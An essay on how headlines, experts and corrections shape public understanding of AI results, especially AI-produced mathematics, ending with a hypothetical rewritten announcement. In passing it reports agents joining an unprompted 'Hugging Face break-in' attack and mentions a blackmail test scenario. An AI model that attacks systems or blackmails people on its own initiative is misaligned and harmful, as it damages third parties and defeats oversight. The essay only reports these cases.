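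Headlines about AI rarely give a range and instead rely on words like "may" and "claims". Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, found that people roughly sort health headlines into three levels of strength, with "increases" at the top, "can increase" in the middle, and "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with" together at the bottom. If this holds for AI, readers can tell "proves" from "may have proved", but can't tell the "may" in Il Post's headline from the "may" in TechSpot's, though the two headlines were about very different Riemann proofs.

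Explaining the reason for doubt may work better than hedging alone. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. The students trusted both the scientist and the journalist more when the scientist acknowledged the study's limits. Among shoppers who read similar articles, trust rose only in the journalist. But in a German study of long Covid, a scientist who stressed how little the data could show lost some trust.

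Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises older American research on environmental risks, in which officials who gave a range seemed honest and competent to 25–49% of people and dishonest or incompetent to 8–20%.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared messages that only argued a case with messages that also gave the risks and unknowns. British readers trusted the balanced message at least as much, and people who started out neutral or sceptical trusted it more. But when the subject was nuclear power, the one-sided message won more support for it. A laboratory that cares more about winning customers than about trust could therefore rationally choose the one-sided message, even if its readers trust it less.

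### One dissenter beside a majority

Reporters also convey doubt by quoting somebody who disagrees. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this misleads readers who already have the exact figures. He showed 393 Americans a table of how a panel of leading economists had answered one of four questions. The economists nearly all agreed on two of the questions (for example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed) and were split on the other two.

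Some participants saw only the table. Others also read a short comment from one economist on each side, and knew Koehler had picked one from each camp. On the questions with a consensus, people who read the comments thought the economists agreed less, and were less willing to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the split questions, the comments made little difference. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in people's ratings of agreement.

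Koehler had found much the same with film reviews. When people saw the most positive and most negative excerpts alongside a count of good and bad reviews, they had more trouble telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in two experiments and 0.59 in a third, where people had to rate each excerpt and so pay attention to it. Two typical excerpts did not clearly make the task harder. The distortion therefore comes from choosing experts for their disagreement rather than from quoting them at all, and many readers fail to allow for that choice even when they know about it.

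Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* found that a statement stressing how widely experts agree reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change. This is compatible with Koehler's finding, since a clear statement can reduce the distortion without removing it.

Reporters covering AI have the extra difficulty that there is often no count of expert opinion to print. Where one exists, it can be wrong, as the 2022 forecasts of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad were. For a proof that Lean has accepted, a count of experts is irrelevant. The Lean certification of the Riemann proof and the Association for Human Mathematics' doubts about certainty are not equal evidence on whether the theorem is true, so a story that sets one against the other only looks balanced.

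Gretton and Mastroianni report that conflicting messages about red meat and cancer reduced trust in scientists, and did so more when researchers contradicted one another than when a single source changed its advice. In one study of environmental policy, a stronger consensus raised support among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who didn't, possibly because it looked like collusion. People who distrust AI companies might react the same way when company researchers all agree.

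### What corrections do

False information can keep affecting people's reasoning after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call *continued influence*. In the classic experiment, people read that a warehouse fire had started near a cupboard full of paint and gas cylinders, then read that the cupboard had been empty. Many still mentioned the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. The effect weakens if the correction supplies another cause, such as arson.

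Two meta-analyses of such experiments found that corrections work but leave some of the false belief in place, though how much remains is unsettled. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that corrections removed most of the effect of false information, leaving a correlation of only 0.05. Corrections worked better when they came from the original source, and worse when people had seen the false claim several times or some time had passed. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples and estimated the remaining false belief at 0.75 standard deviations or more.

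Evidence on how long the effects of corrections last is also mixed. Porter and Wood (*The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, 2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by about 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable two weeks later. Carey, Guess and colleagues (*The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, 2022) found that the effects of fact-checks in the United States, Britain and Canada did not last.

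Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) found in *The Corrections Dilemma* that when a news organisation corrected its own story on social media, readers' beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the organisation fell. An editor who wants to keep readers' trust therefore has a reason to change a headline without announcing the correction.

These results suggest that "GPT-5 found ten published solutions" would have corrected Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems better than "the post was wrong", because it tells readers what happened. But the results probably overstate how well corrections work in practice. Researchers show the correction to everyone in an experiment, and nobody did that for the people who saw Weil's post.

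The experiments also mostly concern claims that were false from the start, whereas many underclaims about AI were reasonable at the time. The closest evidence comes from a Covid-19 vaccine experiment that Gretton and Mastroianni describe. Some people heard a government representative state confidently how well a vaccine worked, and others heard a more uncertain statement. The uncertain statement did not necessarily reduce trust at first. When everyone later learned that the vaccine worked less well than stated, trust fell less among people who had heard the uncertain statement. A commentator who says "today's models can't do this, and I'm not sure about next year's" may benefit in the same way, although the later news would then be that AI does better than expected.

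### Frightening headlines and human-like words

Lennard was not the first to complain that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

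Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

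This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed supply of worry. But critics also argue that extinction risk takes up limited newspaper space, research money and legislators' time, and the experiments did not test that claim.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. The researchers took seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems and wrote two versions of each set. One version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Four groups each read one version, and a fifth read unedited articles warning of catastrophe. The final sample was 815 Americans who passed a reading test and answered questions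 about AI before and after reading.

Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios like those in the earlier table on announcements. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured "little or no effect" of human-like wording on 12 of 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm and whether people might lose control of AI. The evidence was inconclusive on the other measure, how competent AI teachers will be.

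The warnings gave readers a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000). Readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37), but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, which may explain part of the drop.

Placani and other critics of human-like language therefore have less evidence than they might expect. Emily Bender, one of the best known, co-wrote an earlier study that found no overall effect of such language on trust in AI products, and the result is more convincing because it went against her own position. But both studies measured only the effect of a single reading. Participants in neither study had to predict what a system would do on an unfamiliar task, where a word like "reasons" would be most likely to mislead. Apparently no one has tested exaggerated headlines about AI either, such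 as "solved" in place of "found published solutions to".

A live event shifted people's views much more than the headlines had. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject shifted more. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend an event on AI risk aren't typical. It also can't show whether 70% is a better estimate than 50%.

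### Experts and officials as readers

Almost all this evidence comes from ordinary people, usually recruited through paid survey sites, who read one text and answered questions within minutes. Specialists may be harder to influence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had 111 people with a master's-level understanding of machine learning, or at least a year's work in it, rate statements about AI risk before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their views significantly. With so few people divided among several texts, the study could have detected only a large effect, but the result fits the Harvard finding that familiarity makes people less likely to change their views.

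Most legislators are not specialists, and researchers have hardly studied their views on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. Many of the officials felt poorly informed about AI and unprepared to make decisions about it.

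Officials also read under different conditions from people in an online experiment. They have staff who summarise the news, and they can question witnesses, but they hear from lobbyists and have political reasons to prefer one version of a claim. Leach found senators dropping witnesses' hedges at hearings, but nobody seems to have tested whether aides keep a range or a "may" when they turn a news story into a one-page briefing.

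## Which rules for commentary and correction the evidence supports

Mathematicians, journalists and AI researchers have all written advice on how to describe AI results in public. Most of it draws on the writers' own experience, and most of it guards against overclaims.

### What mathematicians have asked for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a conference of about 60 people in the Netherlands in September 2025. A working group published it on 2 June 2026, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. Three of its recommendations concern news coverage. It asks mathematicians to support serious science journalism, particularly about their own subfields, where it takes a specialist to judge how deep or difficult a result is. It asks mathematical organisations to insist on peer review, with press releases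 and blog posts in a supporting role. It tells policymakers "Don't believe the hype" and advises them to consult experts instead of relying on press releases or popular reporting, because companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do.

The declaration's advice to consult experts is good for finding out whether a result is correct and new, as Thomas Bloom showed with the ten Erdős problems. Experts have been less reliable at predicting what AI will do next. Fifteen months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute thought AI was "very far away" from a serious contribution. A senator who followed the declaration's advice might well have consulted him, and the declaration does not warn about underclaims.

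Timothy Gowers did not sign the Leiden Declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he agreed that publicity can run ahead of evaluation but thought this less serious than some of the other threats, since "there seems to be no shortage of people publicly (and rightly) pointing that out". His reasoning fits the Erdős posts, which mathematicians refuted within a weekend. It fits GNoME and o3 less well, because outsiders needed months to examine GNoME and could not run o3 until OpenAI released it.

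Gowers also rejects the recommendation on peer review, because he would be glad to see the journal system replaced. The mathematician profbachman similarly complains in the newsletter *The Leiden Declaration* that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. The insistence on journals is the declaration's weakest rule for news, because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof within a day, while a journal can easily take a year over a much shorter paper.

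Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argue that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians solve problems to understand something. They also complain that companies often announce solutions "in a rush", with no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. They call on mathematicians, companies and society to act urgently, but propose no particular rule.

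Gowers (2026) wrote in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that some mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems, and objected that the letter seemed to call this the wrong attitude. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) included two more replies. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well", because mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, thought it obvious that companies and mathematicians have different aims, and that the medallists should have criticized universities' own habit of rewarding output. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), saw no argument for the medallists' statement that the people who control AI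 will largely decide whether it helps or harms mathematics.

These critics are arguing about what mathematics is for, and evidence about news coverage cannot settle that question. None of them disputes that AI can now solve major problems, and none defends rushed announcements.

Responses to OpenAI's release of 6 October differed more sharply. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) described manuscripts "purporting to contain solutions" and urged the public to view this way of publishing with "due skepticism". "Purporting" was a fair word for several hundred results one day old, and OpenAI did withdraw three proofs that week. But the association did not tell readers that many of the results might be right. More than three weeks later, Calegari (2026) gave readers far more information in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calling the release a watershed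 in the history of mathematics and the papers "atrociously written", and adding that some were wrong.

The most detailed rules come from AGMAI, a group that OpenAI helped bring about. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had earlier approached some mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, they set up an independent, unpaid group of nine instead. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members had signed nothing restricting their public statements beyond the usual confidentiality.

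The group consulted mathematicians, received over 600 replies and published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. It first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on private models at all. For those that continue, it recommends that they:

- search the literature and cite the first source of each idea, even if the model found the idea by itself;
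- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- state whether a proof has a formal, machine-checkable version;
- explain how they chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve;
- deposit results in a repository that no AI laboratory controls and that records later changes;
- refrain from using the results as marketing.

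The last item is probably the least realistic, and reporters don't need it. If a company publishes its failures, readers can discount its advertising for themselves. OpenAI's October release did give the number of problems attempted, so outsiders could work out the success rate.

### Advice for reporters and the experts they call

*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, published in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter, predates the present generation of AI systems, and parts of it are out of date. Its advice on structure holds up well. It warns against leaving limitations until the end of an article and against introducing the people who explain them as "skeptics" who cannot see the technology's potential. But it doesn't warn against making a system look weaker than it is, and its first pitfall is describing AI systems as acting independently of human supervision. A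 reporter who avoided that pitfall when covering the Hugging Face break-in would have left out that about 700 agents joined an attack nobody had told them to make.

Columbia Journalism Review's *How to report better on artificial intelligence* tells reporters to ask where a company got its data and how it treats its workers. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, reproduces a quote in that guide from the researcher Abeba Birhane, who thinks reporters tend to repeat whatever a model's producer says. A speaker at a Reuters Institute event admitted doing this: "when a company says, it's 90% accurate, we just take that." Garance Burke, who wrote the Associated Press's guidelines on covering AI, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask how a system works, how well it performs and who makes money from it.

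The Open Notebook, a site that trains science writers, published a guide on 20 October for reporters whose beats now involve AI. The guide, *AI is Changing Science* (Cutts, 2026), advises them to learn the strengths and weaknesses of the different technologies called "AI" and to judge when a scientist's use of it is noteworthy. Knowing the beat helps with that judgment, because a reporter who has covered chemistry for years is better placed than a technology reporter to ask whether a new crystal is useful.

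In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) advises researchers who work on language software to tell reporters what "reason" or "predict" means in the case at hand, describe the test behind a claim, and accept some everyday shorthand. On inflated expectations, Wilson recalls the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s, when funding collapsed, and suggests talking about successes that people now take for granted, such as spam filters. Wilson derived the advice from general guides to science communication and did not test it on readers. It is also partly meant to sustain public support for the field, so it comes from an interested source.

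Science media centres, such as the original one in London and its Spanish counterpart, supply reporters with expert comments. When a story breaks, the London centre collects short comments from several scientists and sends them to reporters with each scientist's declared interests underneath. It also publishes the full set, so although a reporter can still pick the most vivid comment, anyone can compare it with the rest. The drawback is that ready-made quotations make it easier for reporters not to call anybody, and those who don't call can't ask follow-up questions.

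Experts also need a reason to take part. The Leiden working group calls taking part a responsibility, while Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that universities reward people who can explain mathematics to lawmakers and the public. Rewards are more likely to persuade a young researcher who needs a job.

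### Stating the speaker's stake

A reporter can name a speaker's interest in one clause. Gowers gave a good example in a post explaining why he had not signed the medallists' letter. He has contacts at OpenAI, early access to some models and free use of others, but the company has never paid him. He also runs a group whose work on automatic theorem proving has lost much of its purpose because of language models, which gives him a reason to resent them. Disclosures go out of date, though. Four days after that post, the advisory group that had begun with an approach from OpenAI was announced with Gowers as a member.

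Sceptics have stakes too. Cowen admitted that he has a good deal of personal status tied up in older ways of doing economics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Terence Tao appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before signing the medallists' declaration. Tao later called the video "that infamous advertisement".

Some people go further and exclude speakers who have a stake in the matter. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the dangers of AI, partly to answer the suspicion that such warnings are company hype (Green, 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). This Green is an Oxford mathematician, not the Michigan critic of hype who shares his name. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated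 with the AI industry. The rule made the letter harder to dismiss, but it also excluded one of the people who knew the systems best.

The best objection to disclosure is that readers don't know how to adjust for it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers who could see a jar of coins up close helped other people guess its value, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Readers may also discount too much and ignore a claim because of who made it, as doubters did with Demis Hassabis's forecast about the Millennium problems. So a reporter should disclose the source's stake and then give the evidence, because readers can't tell from the stake alone which way to adjust or how far.

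### Saying what somebody has checked

"OpenAI ran the Lean check, and no outsider has yet repeated it" is more useful than "OpenAI claims" because it gives the reason for doubt and lets readers know what to look for next. Giving the reason also seems to preserve trust better than a hedge with no explanation. During the Riemann coverage, Scientific American described the remaining checks, which let its readers follow a story that changed within a day.

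Finding out whether anyone outside the company has verified a claim takes a phone call or two on deadline. Reporters may also turn the result into a formula. Hardly any claim about an unreleased model has had an independent check, so "nobody outside the company has verified this" would soon appear in every story, and readers would skip it. It is better to say whether a check is possible and whether the company has refused one, because a company's refusal to let METR test its model would be news, while a lack of outside comment on the first afternoon is not.

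### Separating the five questions

The five questions are whether a result is correct, whether it is new, how much the AI did alone, how hard the problem was, and whether the skill carries over. Calegari answers several of them separately in the opening paragraphs, writing that some of OpenAI's papers were wrong, the attribution was poor and the best ideas were tremendous, but that the release barely touched the main questions of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. Kevin Weil's Erdős post shows the problem with answering all five in one sentence.

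Commentators should also distinguish the number of documents from the number of problems. Calegari and the Association for Human Mathematics both put the October release at more than 700 documents, while Leech and colleagues counted results on 372 problems. Each count is defensible, but "OpenAI solves 700 problems" would be wrong.

A story with five separate answers is longer, and they won't fit in a headline. On the first day, several of the answers will also be unknown. Reporters copy a cautious main claim far more often than a separate caveat, so the main claim should itself answer whichever question it raises. A headline that says an AI worked "alone" must be accurate about how much help the AI had, but the difficulty of the problem can be covered later in the story.

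### Describing the test

In news about alignment-relevant capabilities, the most useful details are what the testers told the system, which options it had, how many runs they made and how many succeeded. Anthropic published all of this about the blackmail scenario, so reporters could have included it with almost no extra work. The evidence for including these details comes from individual cases, since nobody seems to have tested whether readers draw better conclusions when a story describes the set-up.

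Readers may take "in a test" to mean "harmless", but the Hugging Face break-in was not harmless. A reporter should also say whether the system affected anything outside the test. If the test was artificial, it helps to explain what would have to be true for the same thing to happen in ordinary use.

### Giving a probability, a date and a reason to change one's mind

Unlike most comments on AI, a forecast with a number and a deadline can be scored for accuracy. In experiments, giving a range barely reduced trust in the source, so an expert who says "between 20% and 40% by the end of 2027" is unlikely to lose much of readers' trust. Editors may dislike the clutter. Many experts will refuse to give a figure on the phone, and a figure made up on the spot looks more precise than it is. Readers also can't judge a speaker's calibration from one forecast. A science media centre could reduce both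 problems by asking every expert the same dated question and publishing all the answers with the median.

People who dislike percentages often propose a fixed vocabulary instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives each of its likelihood terms a range of probabilities, and the American and British intelligence services have their own scales.

| IPCC term | IPCC | American intelligence | British intelligence |
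|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 95–99% ("almost certain") | 95–100% ("almost certain") |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% ("highly likely") |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 45–55% ("roughly even chance") | 40–50% ("realistic possibility") |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% ("highly unlikely") |

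The scales define "very likely" differently. If a commentator's "very likely" claims come true 17 times out of 20, that rate is within the American scale's range for the term but below the IPCC's. The IPCC's terms also overlap, so a 99% chance is both "likely" and "virtually certain", though readers who hear "likely" will not think of 99%.

Fixed scales exist because people use words for probability very differently. In 1951 American analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65/35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

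Defining probability terms doesn't stop the public from misreading them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. Even when they could consult the panel's definitions, people read both "very likely" and "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range beside the term, as in "very likely (more than 90%)", brought their answers closer to the official meaning. Readers of health headlines also distinguish only about three levels of strength, so they need numbers to follow a scale with six or more steps.

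The IPCC has a second scale, from very low to very high confidence, for how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. AI news would also benefit from separating the strength of the evidence from the probability, since a forecast of 50% can follow from years of data or from none. But people can easily mistake "medium confidence" for a probability of about half. A newsroom would do better to describe the evidence plainly, with phrases such as "the company says", "outsiders are checking" and "outsiders have confirmed", and to keep percentages for forecasts.

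Experts can also name in advance what would change their minds. Kevin Buzzard published four test questions for AI-written proofs eight days before Levent Alpöge posted the Riemann proof, and Lean's maintainers then answered them in order. Because he had published them first, nobody could accuse Buzzard of inventing a new obstacle to avoid admitting that an AI had succeeded. The claim that "AI has hit a wall" has never been settled because its supporters named no such test.

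Gowers has noticed that when mathematicians say a system "does X but it doesn't do Y", companies feel challenged to do Y. Success on Y may then reflect months of preparation for that task and be weaker evidence of the system's general ability. Experts can avoid this problem by naming a kind of task and letting an independent tester choose the examples.

### When to wait for a release

Many overclaims begin when someone asks an expert how important a result is before the expert has seen it. After a call with a member of OpenAI's staff, Gowers spent an evening believing that the company's model had proved a conjecture it had in fact disproved. A sensible rule is to report what a company says at once, with attribution, and to hold comments on the result's significance until an expert has read a written account of it.

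The wait can last from a few hours to more than a year. For Navier–Stokes it was a few hours. OpenAI's announcement about 100 open problems preceded the proofs by 15 days. Scientific American reported that a journal published AlphaProof's methods more than a year after Google DeepMind announced, in 2024, that the system had solved three hard competition problems. A reporter who waits while rivals publish may lose the story.

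The rule would also let a company avoid expert criticism by releasing nothing, which it is most likely to do when the evidence concerns hacking or deception. Waiting for the files would have been pointless with the Hugging Face break-in. The rule should therefore apply to praise and superlatives but never to warnings about harm to others, which reporters can publish along with a description of the state of the evidence.

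Companies can avoid most of the delay in expert assessment by giving experts early access to a result. OpenAI had nine outside mathematicians check the disproof of the unit distance conjecture before announcing it, so their assessments came out with the result. Early access creates a tie between the experts and the company, which should be disclosed.

### Correcting in both directions

None of the Leiden Declaration, the eighteen pitfalls or Wilson's advice includes a recommendation to correct underclaims. The main reason to correct them is their consequences. For example, an official who still believes in 2026 that language models cannot reason through a new problem will prepare for the wrong dangers. There is little evidence that underclaims last longer than overclaims.

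Editors can fairly reply that a story that was accurate when it appeared contains no error. "AI cannot prove research-level theorems" was a reasonable claim in 2023, and a correction would wrongly suggest that the reporter had blundered. Routinely updating old stories whenever a company releases something better would also give companies free advertising. A dated note, such as "Since this article appeared, AI systems have proved several such theorems," avoids implying that the reporter made a mistake. To limit the advertising, newsrooms could reserve these notes for articles that people still read or cite, and for abilities that bear on safety. An underclaim that contradicted evidence available on the day, such as "may have fallen" two days after the Lean certification, deserves an ordinary correction.

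Corrections seem to work better when they come from the source of the false claim, which is a reason to update the original story. Corrections also lose an outlet some trust, which tempts editors to change a headline silently. A silent change protects new readers but leaves everyone who saw the old version misinformed. Vice handled the drone story better by logging each change with a time. An outlet should also change the headline in the page's address, in search results and in the original social media post, or at least reply to that post from the same account. Even then, it can't recall copies that other publishers have reprinted or rewritten.

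### One announcement, rewritten

Suppose a company called Corvane announces that its unreleased model, Tarn, has done a week of AI research. According to the technical appendix, Corvane's staff gave Tarn one attempt at each of 40 projects, all on making image-recognition software faster. The staff judged that Tarn matched the result of a team of human researchers in six projects, but engineers had stepped in during four of them.

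| | First version | Under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | "Tarn independently completed a week-long research project, matching a team of PhD scientists." | "Tarn matched a human team on 6 of 40 week-long projects to speed up image-recognition software, and our engineers helped with 4 of the 6. We chose the projects and graded the results. Nobody outside Corvane has tested Tarn." |
| Headline | "AI scientist does a week's research with no humans needed" | "Company says its AI matched researchers in 6 of 40 projects, mostly with help" |
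| Expert quote | "This changes everything. Human researchers are finished," said a leading computer scientist. | "I'd say there's a 30% chance that some AI will finish half of these projects unaided by December 2028. If outsiders repeat the test and Tarn manages more than five of 40 alone, I'd go above 50%," said a computer scientist who advises Corvane for a fee and has read the appendix. |

The first announcement is literally true, because Tarn did complete two projects without help. It is still an overclaim, since most readers will assume that Tarn can usually do this.

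A sceptic who replied that Tarn "fails 95% of the time" would have the arithmetic right, since it succeeded unaided in two of 40 attempts. But with so few successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Even 5% may be enough to matter. If attempts succeed or fail independently, 14 copies of Tarn working on similar projects have about an even chance of at least one unaided success, and a company that can recognise the success automatically can discard the rest. A legislator thinking about AI systems that improve other AI systems needs all three figures (six, four and 40).

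The rewritten version still doesn't cover whether the skill extends beyond image software. Corvane didn't test that, and the reporter should say so in the story. The new headline is also duller and a little longer, and a rival outlet may well run the old one.

Four months later an outside group repeats the test, and Tarn completes nine of 40 projects alone. The outlet changes the headline to "AI did a week's research unaided in 9 of 40 outside tests", adds a dated note with the old wording, and announces the change from the account that shared the original. The reporter then calls the computer scientist, who has already explained what such a result would mean.
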